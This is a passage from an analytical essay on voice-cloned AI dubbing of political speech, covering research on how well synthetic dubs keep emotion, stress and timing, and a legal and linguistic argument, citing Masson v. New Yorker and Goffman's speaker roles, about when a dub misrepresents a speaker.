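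But the emotion score doesn't distinguish between losing an emotion and replacing it with another. Under the instructions, human raters give a 1 both when an excited performance becomes calm narration and when sadness becomes happiness. A chain that averages 1.7 may be flattening most emotions or replacing many of them, and these errors would change the prime minister's threat in very different ways.

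### Putting the stress on the right word

Emphasis is easier to mark in text than anger, because it belongs to particular words. *StressTransfer* (Chen, Song and Nakamura, 2025) presents a model that translates English audio into Chinese text and tags the words that need stress. A synthesizer then reads the tagged text aloud. If a government spokesman says "We did not promise THEM money", the model should tag the Chinese word for "them".

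EmphST-Bench is a test built from 218 recorded English sentences, averaging seven words each. Language models translated the sentences into Chinese and carried over the marked stress, and human experts then corrected the results. The reference answers therefore reflect the experts' judgement of which Chinese words a speaker should stress.

Four experts listened to short sentences of synthetic Chinese speech and judged whether the emphasis was correct. StressTransfer did best, with correct emphasis in 46.0% of sentences, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same kind of synthesizer (45.0%), OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio (41.3%) and one of Meta's Seamless models (11.0%).

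Much of the failure occurred during speech synthesis. Gemini had marked the right emphasis in 68.4% of its written translations, so roughly a third of its correct tags seem to have had no effect on the synthesized speech. The comparison is approximate because a language model judged the text and people judged the speech, but a follow-up study from the same group supports it.

For *Evaluating and Preserving Lexical Stress in English-to-Chinese Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded two Mandarin speakers stressing chosen syllables in 418 sentences. They used the recordings to train a synthesizer to follow stress tags, without changing the translation model. Six bilingual listeners heard 20 translated sentences from each system. The emphasis fell on the right word about 17% of the time with the ordinary synthesizer and 78% with the retrained one. Three other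 systems, including GPT-4o-audio, scored between 12% and 25%. Most of the improvement came from less than three hours of suitable recordings, so misplaced stress in a dub may be easy to fix, at least for short Chinese sentences with one clear emphasis.

The two studies give very different figures for similar systems. StressTransfer with an ordinary synthesizer scored 46% in the first and 17% in the second, while GPT-4o-audio scored 41% and 25%. The listeners, sample and synthesizer version all differed between the studies, so a percentage from either one means little without the test conditions.

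Song and colleagues also propose an automatic measure, which agreed with the majority of listeners in 79% of cases. It counts a success only when a stressed English word corresponds to a stressed Chinese character, so a translator who conveyed the emphasis through word order or a particle would get no credit. It also checks only the words that the speaker stressed, so a voice that stressed every word in "We did not promise them money" would get a perfect score. The measure can therefore detect lost emphasis but not invented emphasis, which is the error that could turn the spokesman's denial into a hint.

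### When the translation is too long

Poor timing can spoil an otherwise good synthetic delivery. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HOMURA*, had leading language models translate 1,000 passages from Chinese videos, then synthesized the English. Without length control, the speech ran 32% over the time available. English needs only about 3% more syllables than Mandarin for the same content, but the models used about 35% more. Most of the overrun therefore came from wordiness, which a system can reduce without necessarily losing anything the speaker said.

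A voice that has to fit such a translation into the original slot must speak about a third faster. A slow, deliberate warning then sounds hurried, even though the words and pitch are the same. The alternative is to shorten the text, but this is hard for language models because, as *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, they have no direct information about how long a text takes to say. Modern synthesizers add to the difficulty because they set their pace from the whole text and the speaker's characteristics. In *Length Aware Speech Translation for Video Dubbing* (2025), the model therefore writes several versions of different lengths, and the system picks the one whose estimated duration is closest to the original. The paper also notes that forcing a translation into the remaining time often leads to unnatural phrasing.

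Cui and colleagues instead trained a model to be brief, by rewarding it for staying within a syllable limit and keeping the meaning. Its English translations fit the available length almost exactly. To check the meaning, they translated the English back into Chinese and looked for the "core events" of the original. On a scale where 1 means that every passage kept all of its core events, the score fell only from about 0.94 to 0.925. When they rewarded the model for making its translations as short as possible, the English had roughly half as many syllables as the Chinese, and the score dropped to 0.81.

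The check may understate what was lost for the sake of good timing, because it covers only nouns, names and numbers and what the passage says about them. The model saved time in its shortest translations partly by removing "nonessential modifiers". A translation of "We will probably sign in March" could therefore omit "probably" and still count as complete.

Time limits can do less damage if the translation and the voice are adjusted to each other. *X-Dubbing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for dubbing French TEDx talks into English. Its translator works from the audio and adds pause markers to the English text, and its voice follows those pauses and the visible mouth movements. The researchers then synthesized several candidate translations of each clip and trained the translator toward those that were both accurate and easy to speak in time.

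The English speech was within 20% of the original's length in 97% of clips, compared with 68% to 75% for four earlier systems. Its pauses also matched the original's better, with an overlap of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary chain built from the same underlying models. Translation quality was slightly higher than the chain's (a BLEU score of 42.3 against 41.9). Fifteen people who watched 12 clips rated the naturalness of the pace, pauses and rhythm at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.54 for the chain.

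Choi and colleagues also tried searching through paraphrases for the one that best matched the speaker's lip movements. The match improved, but the BLEU score fell from 41.9 to 26.8. BLEU also falls when rewording leaves the meaning intact, so the drop probably overstates the loss of meaning. Even so, publishers should be wary of rewording a minister's translated speech to fit the lip movements.

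### What professional dubbers sacrifice

Human dubbers also have to trade off timing, lip sync and meaning, so their choices give a baseline for judging machine dubbing. For *Dubbing in Practice*, Brannon, Virkar and Thompson (2022) collected 319.57 hours of television from 54 Amazon Studios titles. Their main comparisons use about 36 hours of English originals and professional dubs in German and Spanish.

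The dubs matched the original's lip movements less closely than its timing. Even when the speaker's mouth was visible, the dub had the same mouth shape as the original for only about 12% of the speaking time. The original and dubbing actors spoke simultaneously for an average of 66% of the time that either was speaking, and in 4.3% of lines they did not overlap at all. Having the speaker's mouth on screen raised the average overlap only from 66% to 68%.

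Dubbers kept a natural pace. Their speaking rate varied less than that of the original actors, whereas rushing and slowing down to fit the picture would have made it vary more. They also seem to have preserved the meaning, since automatic quality scores were no lower for lines spoken on screen, where the pressure to match the picture is greatest, than for lines spoken off screen.

The finding about meaning is the least secure, because such scores can miss a small change that matters. Film dubbers also take liberties that would be unacceptable in a news interview. Brannon and colleagues give an example from the literature in which an omelette that the audience can't see may become a pie, because "pie" fits the actor's lips better. In a minister's speech about farm subsidies, replacing eggs with pastry would change the policy being described. The order of priorities still suits political dubbing.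 An English sentence that ends half a second after the minister's mouth has closed looks clumsy, but it doesn't mislead viewers about what the minister said or how the minister said it.

Professional dubbers also carry over some of the original delivery, because they can hear it. Brannon and colleagues matched each English word with its translation and found that when an actor raised the pitch on a word, the dubbing actor tended slightly to do the same. The correlation was 0.11 for matched words and about zero for unmatched words in the same line. They concluded that these effects would be nearly impossible to reproduce with a chain that cannot record emotion or emphasis.

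A larger study, *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (Xie, Ulgen and colleagues, August 2026), examined the same question in finer detail. It covered about 16,000 pairs of lines for each of three language pairs, German–English, English–Spanish and English–French. The researchers rearranged the pitch and loudness of the translated words to follow the word order of the original, then measured how closely the two patterns matched. They used the dubbing actors' delivery as the standard because they had no ideal delivery to compare with.

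| Feature | Correlation between original and dub | After shuffling the words |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.23 to 0.25 | about 0.01 |
| Loudness | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Length of the line | 0.88 to 0.89 | not tested |

The similarity is real, since it nearly vanishes when the words are shuffled, but it is weak. Of the four word classes compared, nouns contributed the most, but leaving them out lowered the correlation by only about 0.02 for pitch and 0.04 for loudness. Some of the weakness comes from errors in matching words and tracking pitch, and some may come from actors who missed the original emphasis. Good dubbing surely explains some of it too, because a German actor who wants to sound as sarcastic as the English original has to use German intonation. A developer who trained a system to copy the source's pitch as closely as possible would be training it to do something professional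 actors don't do.

Professional human dubbing is still much better than synthetic dubbing. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) had native speakers compare human and synthetic versions of 50 emotional dialogue clips in English and Japanese, and the human version was preferred every time.

In the same study's dubbing tests, systems that scored higher on a widely used automatic measure of naturalness tended to get lower ratings from listeners for how well the emotion survived (a correlation of −0.90). The exact figure means little because the test compared only four or five versions, but the direction is plausible, since a shaking or shouting voice is a less regular signal than a calm one. A publisher who chooses a synthesizer by its naturalness score could end up with the one that removes the most anger.

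### Training on human dubs

If actors know how to carry a feeling from one language to another, a system could learn from their recordings. Zhang, Ulgen and colleagues tried this with television dubs in *Holistic Parallel Supervision for Expressive Speech to Speech Translation* (November 2026). The original and the dub have different actors, so a model trained directly on the pairs would also learn to change the speaker's voice. To prevent this, the researchers used voice conversion software to give the English dubbing actor the voice of the original German or Spanish actor. They then trained models to translate the converted English into the unaltered original, so the training target was a real actor's performance with no synthetic speech.

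For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on a standard dataset with synthetic target speech. Nine listeners rated how expressive the English-to-Spanish results were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Trained on synthetic speech | Trained on human dubs |
|---|---|---|
| TransVIP | 1.82 | 2.24 |
| Dub-S2ST | 2.88 | 3.59 |
| DirectS2ST | 2.13 | 3.42 |

All three models improved, which suggests that poor training material causes much of the flatness in synthetic delivery. However, the listeners heard only ten sentences, and the translations were still weak. DirectS2ST, the model that gained most, had a BLEU score of just 14 from English to Spanish. It learned to translate from scratch, so a stronger translation model might do much better with the same recordings. Until someone trains a stronger model on them, a publisher could not safely use such a system for a head of government.

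### From television drama to political speech

None of these tests used a corpus of political speeches. Drama supplies the largest share of STEB, the studies of human dubbing rely on scripted television, and Zhang and colleagues tested their models on sentences that speakers had recorded in seven expressive styles. Actors express emotion so that an audience can hear it, but politicians often restrain theirs. A politician may make "We will not forget this" menacing just by speaking slightly slower and more quietly. A system that can reproduce a shout from a television drama might well miss those changes, so the emotion scores probably overstate how well the systems handle guarded political speech.

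Ordinary read speech, by contrast, contains too little emotion. Koudounas and colleagues suspect that the read sentences in standard benchmarks hide differences between systems, because a flat translation of a flat original loses nothing. A good score on such material is no evidence that a system can handle an angry speech.

Koudounas and colleagues also tested the material closest to politics, 48 half-minute clips of conversational speech from the European Parliament's multimedia centre, in English and four other languages. For translation into English, listeners preferred the best chain as often as the human version. For translation out of English, they preferred the human version in 89% of the clips. The parity into English is impressive, but listeners were choosing the better version overall, so accurate words in a pleasant voice may have been enough to win. Choi and colleagues used TEDx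 talks, which resemble speeches in that one person addresses an audience, but they did not test whether the translation preserved the speaker's attitude.

Political speeches should be easier than drama in some respects, since they usually have one speaker, a good microphone and no background music, but their length makes them harder. STEB's clips last 3 to 30 seconds and EmphST-Bench's sentences last about four seconds, so neither can show whether a voice that starts quietly reaches its climax ten minutes later. A system that translates each sentence separately could give each one a reasonable tone and still lose the variation in tone across the whole speech.

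Translators working to a time limit are especially likely to cut repetition. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in June 1940 that "we shall fight on the beaches, we shall fight on the landing grounds", and continued in the same pattern through the fields, the streets and the hills. A translator could shorten this to "we shall fight on beaches, landing grounds, fields, streets and hills". That version would save several seconds and pass a check for missing nouns, but without the repeated "we shall fight" it would sound like a list of places instead of a vow.

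## When a translation becomes a misrepresentation

A translation misrepresents a speaker when it leads the audience to attribute to them something material that the source does not support. Every translation changes something, and many changes do no harm. A wrong word can clearly misrepresent a speaker, as when Zelensky's crackdown became a slap on the wrist. It takes more argument to show that a wrong tone can too, because a dub that turned Churchill's "we shall fight" passage into a list of places would make him sound less determined but wouldn't obviously misrepresent him.

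### The dub as a quotation

The argument has four premises:

1. The publisher of a voice-cloned dub presents it as direct quotation.
2. Direct quotation shows how a person spoke as well as what the person said.
3. Anyone who shows how a real person spoke answers for material falsehoods in the showing.
4. A dub can have every word right and the manner materially wrong.

If all four are true, a dub can misrepresent a speaker without containing a single mistranslated word.

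The idea that a dub is a quotation rests on its grammar. A reporter who writes "The minister said that he would resign" uses indirect speech, where the words and the point of view are the reporter's. In "The minister said, 'I will resign'", the words are supposed to be the minister's own. A dub uses "I" for the minister throughout and leaves out "the minister said". People sometimes do the same in conversation. Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, points out that someone asked what another person said can answer "Shut the window", and everyone will understand that the words are somebody else's. They understand because they know who is really talking. A voice-over also lets its audience know that someone else is talking, but a cloned voice coming from the speaker's own face does not.

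In *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig made the best-known case that quotation shows how something was said. They argued that to quote people is to demonstrate what they did, much as one might demonstrate a friend's limp by limping, while indirect speech only describes it. This explains why a storyteller can quote a colleague in a whining voice, or quote an engine, which has no words to repeat. Speakers do seem to quote this way. Blackwell (2015) found high levels of vocal and bodily demonstration in direct quotations, and lower levels of both in other kinds.

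The evidence from readers is more mixed. In Yao's *Mental Simulations of Phonological Representations Are Causally Linked to Silent Reading* (2021), people read tongue twisters presented as direct speech, indirect speech or ordinary narration. The twisters interfered more with silent reading in direct speech, which suggests that readers were "hearing" the quoted words in their heads. But Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan's *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations* (2013) found no sign that quotation makes the manner of speaking more memorable. Participants read sentences containing an adverb such as "rudely" or "respectfully", then said whether that word had appeared. They answered slightly more slowly after direct speech, by 65 milliseconds in one experiment and 42 in its repeat. Direct speech did improve memory for exact wording, raising a standard measure of recognition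 from 1.55 to 1.88 in one experiment and from 1.57 to 1.90 in another.

Quotation marks alone, then, may not make people attend to how somebody spoke. That matters less for a dub, because its audience can hear the rudeness. The result for wording is more worrying. If it also holds for speech, viewers of a dub will remember a translator's phrase better because they heard it as the president's own.

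The third premise is a moral claim, which an example supports better than an experiment could. Suppose a witness tells the police, "He said, 'I know where you live'", and growls the quoted words. If the man actually said them cheerfully to a neighbour who had offered him a lift, the witness has given a false account of him, even though every word is accurate. An impressionist who growls the same line on a comedy show has not, because nobody treats the performance as evidence. People do treat quotations as evidence, and according to *Quote … Unquote. Direct Quotation As A Strategic Manoeuvre* (2006), many writers quote directly to prove that someone holds an opinion and can be held accountable for it. If a publisher wants viewers to treat a dubbed interview as evidence about a president, it can't excuse the tone as entertainment.

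The tests of synthetic delivery bear out the last premise, since the systems that translated the words best were the worst at preserving emotion.

### Who voices, who composes and who is committed

A dub can mislead partly because the word "speaker" covers several jobs. Goffman separated three of them. The animator produces the sound. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) illustrates the split with a press secretary (the animator) who reads out a text by a speechwriter (the author) on behalf of a head of state (the principal).

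| Role | A minister's speech in parliament | The same speech in a voice-cloned dub |
|---|---|---|
| Animator | The minister | The speech synthesizer |
| Author | The minister or a speechwriter | The same people for the ideas, a translator or translation model for the words |
| Principal | The minister | The minister, as far as listeners can tell |

Goffman mentioned simultaneous translation as a case in which one person openly voices another's words. He added that the original speaker has often committed himself to words that someone else wrote. Politicians are used to this, so a translator does not misrepresent them merely by composing the English sentence. However, a minister who reads a speechwriter's text has seen it and chosen to say it, while a dubbed minister may never have seen the English.

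The scheme also has no separate role for whoever decides the delivery. In ordinary talk the animator decides it, so when a press secretary sounds bored, reporters attribute the boredom to the press secretary. In a voice-cloned dub, a model picks the pitch and pace, but if the result sounds bored, the audience hears the minister's voice and attributes the boredom to the minister. Goffman observed that people normally assume one individual fills all three roles, and a cloned voice encourages that assumption when it is false.

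### Why labels and selectivity do not settle the matter

Many viewers know they are watching a dub, so they can infer that the speaker did not say those English words. They still can't infer whether the speaker was angry, because some dubbing systems copy anger from the source and others guess it from the text. The courtroom experiments with interpreters showed that even an obvious intermediary doesn't fully protect a speaker.

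A more specific label might do better. If viewers couldn't miss a notice that the tone was synthetic and did not reproduce the speaker's, the publisher would no longer be presenting the delivery as quotation, and the argument would apply only to the words. A small notice may not have much effect, though, when the voice sounds furious.

Another reply is that all depiction is selective. Clark and Gerrig insisted on this themselves. For example, someone who quotes a colleague may copy the impatience but not the accent. Quotation also does not imply special care. In a 1993 study by Elizabeth Wade and Herbert Clark, people watched videotaped conversations and then described them to a listener. Those asked to be entertaining used mostly direct quotation, while those asked to be accurate used direct and indirect speech about equally.

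Leaving a feature out is different from replacing it. A friend who quotes the prime minister in her own flat voice leaves out his tone, and nobody thinks she is claiming that he spoke like her. A synthetic voice can't leave tone out like this, because it gives every word some pitch, pace and warmth. These all sound equally real, so viewers can't tell which features came from the original and which the software made up.

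Every translation loses something, so calling every loss a misrepresentation would make the term meaningless. The argument depends only on some losses being material, though it is hard to say which.

### A three-part test

Three questions can separate a harmless change from a misrepresentation:

1. What would a reasonable listener to the dub attribute to the speaker?
2. Would a competent listener to the source attribute it to the speaker too?
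3. If not, does the difference matter?

"Attribute" covers claims and promises, but also attitudes, abilities and events, such as anger, a command of English or a burst of laughter. When the prime minister says coldly of an unhelpful ally, "We will not forget this", a competent listener to the source would attribute resentment, while a listener to a warm-voiced dub would attribute gratitude. The difference matters because the ally's government, and everyone watching it, would respond differently to the two. The dub misrepresents the prime minister, even though a word-by-word check would find nothing wrong.

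The reasonable listener is an ordinary member of the dub's likely audience, who hears it with whatever title, label and surrounding material come with it. The same dubbed sentence can therefore pass within a full speech but fail as a ten-second clip, because someone who has heard the prime minister complain about the ally for five minutes will discount a warm voice.

The competent source listener speaks the original language well and knows the setting, including how politicians there usually talk. Someone who has never heard a debate in the British House of Commons might mistake routine jeering for serious disorder. The test is deliberately not based on what the speaker meant. If a minister tells a joke so badly that nobody in the room notices it, a dub that makes the joke obvious credits him with wit he did not show. His intention is still useful evidence when the recording is unclear.

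An omission misrepresents a speaker only if it leads people to believe something false. Cutting "probably" from a government's forecast does this, because it makes the government sound more certain than it was. A dub that cuts a digression about fishing would not mislead most listeners about the speaker, though a historian who needs the complete record could fairly complain.

Applying the test takes some judgement because listeners vary, but it makes disagreements more specific. For example, a publisher and a critic may both accept "we hit everyone's hands" as a translation of Zelensky's words but disagree about what Americans would understand by it. They can check this by asking some Americans.

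### What makes a difference material

Judges have long had to decide which changes to a person's words matter. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) is especially useful because it concerned quotations whose originals were largely on tape.

Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freud's theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him and published a two-part article in *The New Yorker* in December 1983, with long passages of his talk in quotation marks. Masson came across as vain and reckless, apparently in his own words, and he sued for libel. When the case reached the Supreme Court, six passages were still in dispute, and none of them appeared in the same form in more than 40 hours of recordings. Malcolm said that some conversations had taken place off tape and that she had typed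 up notes of them. Since there had not yet been a trial, the justices had to assume that Masson's account was right wherever the tapes did not contradict it, and decide whether a jury could find the quotations false.

The Court thought it unworkable to treat every knowing change beyond grammar or syntax as a falsehood, as Masson wanted. Even with a recording, journalists have to punctuate speech and make rambling remarks intelligible, and they may sensibly correct an obvious slip, such as one name used in place of another. The Court held that a deliberate alteration counts as a falsehood only if it produces a "material change in the meaning", and it took meaning to include anything "conveyed by the manner or fact of expression". It also noted that punctuation can distort a remark whose meaning depends on the stress on one word, and that an exact quotation can mislead if it is out of context.

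| What the article had Masson say | What he said on tape | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues treated him like an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him too junior to be seen with in public | Yes |
| He would make Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was priceless; elsewhere, he looked forward to great parties there | Yes, though this was a closer question |
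| He took a family name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| He didn't know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He had said it because it was true | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | He stood alone against all other analysts | Yes |
| A colleague who asked him to keep silent because it was honourable "had the wrong man" | The colleague had also suggested that silence would save face and might get his job back | Yes |

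Several of these findings apply to dubbing. Masson had made grand claims on tape, including that analysis "stands or falls with me now", but the justices found that nothing in the recordings had the "arrogant and unprofessional tone" of the line about the greatest analyst, and they treated that tone as part of what made the difference material. In the "wrong man" passage, the main fault was that Malcolm cut the colleague's appeals to self-interest, which made Masson seem to reject honour itself. A dubbing system that shortens a minister's answer to fit the available time could misrepresent the minister in the same way.

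The lower court had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's statement and not the writer's interpretation of it. It contrasted Malcolm's article with an earlier case, in which a magazine reviewer deserved some latitude because the sound of music through a pair of loudspeakers is hard to describe. By the same reasoning, readers can treat a journalist's statement that the president "sounded irritated" as an interpretation. But if a publisher makes the president's own voice sound irritated, listeners have no sign that the irritation is an interpretation.

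The opinion also quotes a California ruling that a single sentence can be libellous even when it is buried in a much longer text. An average quality score would hide such a sentence.

Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, thought the majority too lenient. In his view, a reporter who puts words in quotation marks knowing that the person never said them has published a knowing falsehood, whether or not the meaning changes. Under that rule, every dub would be a knowing falsehood, since the speaker said none of the words in it. White's remedy for a reporter who is unsure, leaving out the quotation marks, is more useful. A publisher who cannot vouch for a synthetic delivery can similarly use subtitles, or have a narrator report that "the minister said that he would resign".

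Only the idea of materiality in *Masson* applies straightforwardly to translation. *Masson* interprets American libel law, which protects reputations. A dub that made a bully sound gentle would misrepresent him, but he would have little basis for a libel claim because it wouldn't harm his reputation.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar question in 1980, after a television commentator misquoted the novelist Heinrich Böll. It held that free speech does not protect an incorrect quotation, and that someone who quotes an ambiguous remark according to a particular reading must make clear that this is an interpretation. The court declined to judge accuracy by what an average listener might have understood, because that would take away speakers' control over their own words. This is a fair objection to a test that relies on source listeners. The best answer is to ask what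 competent listeners would agree the speaker had expressed. Under that test, a translator isn't justified in presenting a reading as the speaker's own just because it is one of several defensible ones.

Like those two cases, the American case *Garcia v. Google* did not involve a foreign language, but it did concern an actual dub. A filmmaker dubbed over the lines of an actress who appeared in the film for a few seconds, making her seem to insult the prophet Muhammad. She received death threats and tried to have the film removed from YouTube. The dub clearly fails the three-part test, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against her because she did not own the copyright in her performance. The judges therefore did not have to decide what makes a dub false.

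### Error, bad style and intent to deceive

A translation can misrepresent a speaker without containing an error that an annotator would mark. Many marked errors, such as a lapse into the wrong language, misrepresent nobody because a reasonable listener will blame the software. A mistranslated date may also do no harm if the next sentence corrects it.

Clumsy translation is normally a nuisance, but in a cloned voice it can misrepresent the speaker's competence. A reader who sees "We take this theme with great seriousness" in a subtitle will probably blame the translator. An hour of such sentences in her cloned voice could make an eloquent finance minister seem hardly able to express herself, even though each error is minor.

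Intent is also a separate question, and American libel law distinguishes it sharply from falsity. A public figure must prove both that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Masson eventually lost on the second point. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second of two trials found some quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had been reckless enough for libel.

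The same distinction keeps arguments about dubs from becoming arguments about character. Fridman's critics accused him of twisting Zelensky's words on purpose, but the English line misrepresented Zelensky whether or not Fridman intended it to. Grok's translation of Modi's greeting to the Maldives misrepresented him by inserting anti-India campaigns, though there was no motive behind the error. Intent matters a great deal to how people should treat whoever is responsible, and it can be evidence about what happened, but it does not change what the audience now believes about the speaker. Conversely, a publisher who orders a softer voice to hide a minister's anger has failed to misrepresent the minister if the anger is still plain in the dub.

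### Khrushchev, Morsi, Adams and Hitler

On 18 November 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told Western diplomats at a reception in Moscow that history was on his side, and added "My vas pokhoronim". His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated this literally as "We will bury you." Many Americans took it as a threat to destroy them. A Russian listener could more easily hear it as a boast that communism would outlive capitalism, especially if they knew the line in the *Communist Manifesto* about capitalists producing their own gravediggers. Khrushchev said in 1963 that he had not meant burying anyone with a shovel, and that the West's own working class would do the burying.

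Khrushchev's later explanation deserves only limited weight, since by then he had good reason to sound less menacing. The original remark was hostile in Russian too, and it came two weeks after Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary. The often-suggested alternative "We will outlive you" would have lost the graveside image and much of the rudeness. The literal "We will bury you" was defensible in the room, where the diplomats had just heard him appeal to history. As a four-word headline it misrepresented him, because readers took it as a threat to kill, which competent Russian listeners would not have heard in the whole passage. "We will be at your funeral" might have worked better in headlines, since it keeps the insult without implying that the Soviets would do the killing.

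Mohamed Morsi's case is much easier to judge. In August 2012 Morsi, then president of Egypt, told a summit in Tehran that the government of Syria, Iran's ally, was oppressive and had lost its legitimacy. The live Persian interpretation on Iranian state television replaced Syria with Bahrain, a monarchy with which Iran was on bad terms. Iranian viewers therefore thought Morsi had attacked a government he had not mentioned in that passage, and did not hear his criticism of their own government's ally. Bahrain protested, and the head of the state broadcaster said the interpreter had made a mistake, which many people found hard to believe. By this test, the interpretation misrepresented Morsi whether or not the change was deliberate.

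The Persian version also turned "Arab Spring" into "Islamic Awakening", the Iranian government's preferred name for the uprisings. The name implies a theory about why people had revolted, and viewers would have concluded that Morsi shared it, though nothing he said in Arabic supported that conclusion. This is a problem even if one could defend the name as the term local viewers knew, much as one could defend NHK's subtitle with the Chinese name for the disputed islands.

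In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, revealed that his office had used software to make recorded phone calls in his voice in languages he does not speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls promoted things like city hiring events. Adams misrepresented himself as a speaker of those languages, and he said that people stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. Nothing suggests that the calls got the events wrong, and the mayor's language skills are irrelevant to somebody looking for a job.

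A politician who has learned Yiddish has shown an interest in the people who speak it, which can matter to a voter. Some people who answered the calls evidently gave Adams credit for an effort he had not made, which nobody listening to him in English would have done. The calls therefore conveyed his announcements faithfully but misled listeners about Adams himself. A sentence at the start explaining that software had translated his message would easily have solved the problem. Any unlabelled voice-cloned dub can give the same false impression of fluency, but it matters more when a politician is courting a community in its own language.

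The test does not consider the purpose of a dub. In 2024, far-right accounts on social media circulated English versions of Adolf Hitler's speeches in a synthetic copy of his voice, and some clips drew millions of views. Many who posted them wanted to make him seem reasonable. That purpose is repugnant, but it does not show that the dubs were inaccurate. A museum could use the same audio to explain how he persuaded people.

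An AI-dubbed clip of a Hitler speech could misrepresent him through its delivery or through the choice of excerpt. If the software turns his rising shout into a narrator's measured voice, English listeners will think he sounded calm when German listeners heard him shouting. The choice of excerpt can mislead even if every word is translated correctly. In his speech to the Reichstag on 30 January 1939, Hitler threatened the annihilation of the Jews of Europe, and a clip containing only his complaints about the treatment of Germany could give its audience a false idea of his message. A clip that avoids both faults does not misrepresent him. People who object to it should object that it spreads Nazi propaganda, because if they call it a mistranslation, its defenders can respond by showing that the words are right.

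### Stammers, insults, ambiguity and approval

Suppose a senator has a lifelong stammer and a dubbing system removes it. Listeners to the dub will think she speaks more fluently than she does. Whether this misrepresents her depends on whether the difference matters. Usually it doesn't, because the stammer expresses no attitude and people who know the senator have long since stopped noticing it. Reproducing the stammer could mislead foreign listeners more than removing it, because they might hear it as nervousness or evasion.

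The answer changes if the senator has campaigned on her experience of stammering, or if voters are arguing about a politician's health and the dub hides a recent loss of fluency. A hesitation that is not part of a stammer needs even more care. If a reporter asks a minister whether he took the money, and he waits four seconds before saying "No", the pause may be the most informative part of his answer. A system that automatically closes gaps would treat that pause like the senator's stammer.

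Translating the German minister's jeer about the cups in the cupboard as "My colleague is perhaps mistaken" would make English listeners think him courteous. Since insults affect alliances and careers, that change is material. However, a translator sometimes has to choose a milder-looking word to keep an insult at the same strength. The French word *con* comes from a term for the female genitals, but in everyday use it means something like "idiot". Translating it with the English obscenity that has the same literal sense would make a French minister sound far more vicious than he was. Translators have to compare the insult's effects on the two sets of listeners, and they can't do that with a dictionary alone.

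Politicians are often vague on purpose. In July 1945 the Allies demanded that Japan surrender, and the Japanese prime minister, Kantarō Suzuki, told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the demand. The word can mean to withhold comment or to treat something with silent contempt. English-language reports said that Japan had ignored or rejected the ultimatum. Historians still disagree about which sense Suzuki intended and whether a different translation would have changed anything. If competent Japanese listeners could not tell which he meant, an unambiguous English version attributed to him a decision he had not announced. "We will meet it with silence" would have kept more of the ambiguity.

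In *Masson* and the Böll ruling, the courts refused to let a quoter present one plausible reading as the person's own statement. The same principle applies to tone. If half the journalists in a room think a president's remark about a neighbouring country was a joke and half think it was a threat, a dub with an audible chuckle presents it to foreign audiences as a joke. If the target language doesn't allow the same ambiguity, the translator should pick the meaning that commits the speaker to least, and the audience may still need to be told that the original was ambiguous.

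The last difficult case is a change the speaker has approved. Suppose the German minister regrets his jeer and his office approves an English dub that says "perhaps mistaken". In Goffman's terms, he is now the principal of the English sentence, as he would be of a text by his speechwriter. He has every right to tell English speakers now that his colleague is perhaps mistaken.

His approval of the dub doesn't make it what he said in parliament. If the publisher presents the dub as a new statement for foreign audiences, it misrepresents nothing. But if the publisher lays it over footage of the debate, with the rival's party shouting in the background, viewers will believe that he spoke politely and that his opponents lost their tempers for no reason. His consent means he isn't misrepresented against his will, but it doesn't protect the viewers or the rival from that false impression.

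## Duties of speakers, publishers and platforms

Speakers and audiences can reasonably ask whoever makes a dub to do five things: get consent to use the voice, label the dub visibly, give access to the original, have a person review the dub before release, and correct mistakes promptly. Each duty should go to whoever can carry it out most reliably, which depends on who made the dub. For example, a German minister who has approved a milder English version of an insult he made in parliament has little reason to tell foreigners that the original was ruder.

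| Duty | The speaker's office commissions the dub | A broadcaster makes it | A platform makes it automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the voice | The speaker gives it | The broadcaster asks the speaker or uses another voice | The platform asks the speaker or uses another voice |
| Label | The office puts it in the recording | The broadcaster puts it in the recording | The platform shows it in the player |
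| Original | The office publishes the recording | The broadcaster offers it as a second track or a link | The platform keeps it one tap away |
| Human review | The office hires a translator | The broadcaster's own language staff do it | The platform holds back cloned dubs of officials until somebody has checked them |
| Correction | The office alerts every outlet that used the dub | The broadcaster corrects it in the same programme | The platform notifies the people who watched |

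### Consent to the voice

If the speaker's office commissions the dub, consent is a formality, but its limits should be clear. A minister who agrees to a Spanish version of one speech on fishing quotas hasn't agreed to let next year's press team use the voice for something else. *AI Voice Cloning and Dubbing of Creator Content*, a guide to influencers' contracts by the marketing firm Make Influence, recommends a separate clause that names the languages and platforms, sets a time limit and allows the person to withdraw. A minister's office could use the same terms.

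Requiring consent is more awkward for broadcasters because the speaker could use it to block coverage. A president who has threatened a neighbouring country, for example, may not want foreigners to hear how angry he was. Journalists don't need a politician's permission to translate a public speech, and voice cloning shouldn't change that. But they can translate a speech without copying the speaker's voice, so it is reasonable to require consent only for the clone. If the speaker refuses, the broadcaster can use an actor or a stock voice.

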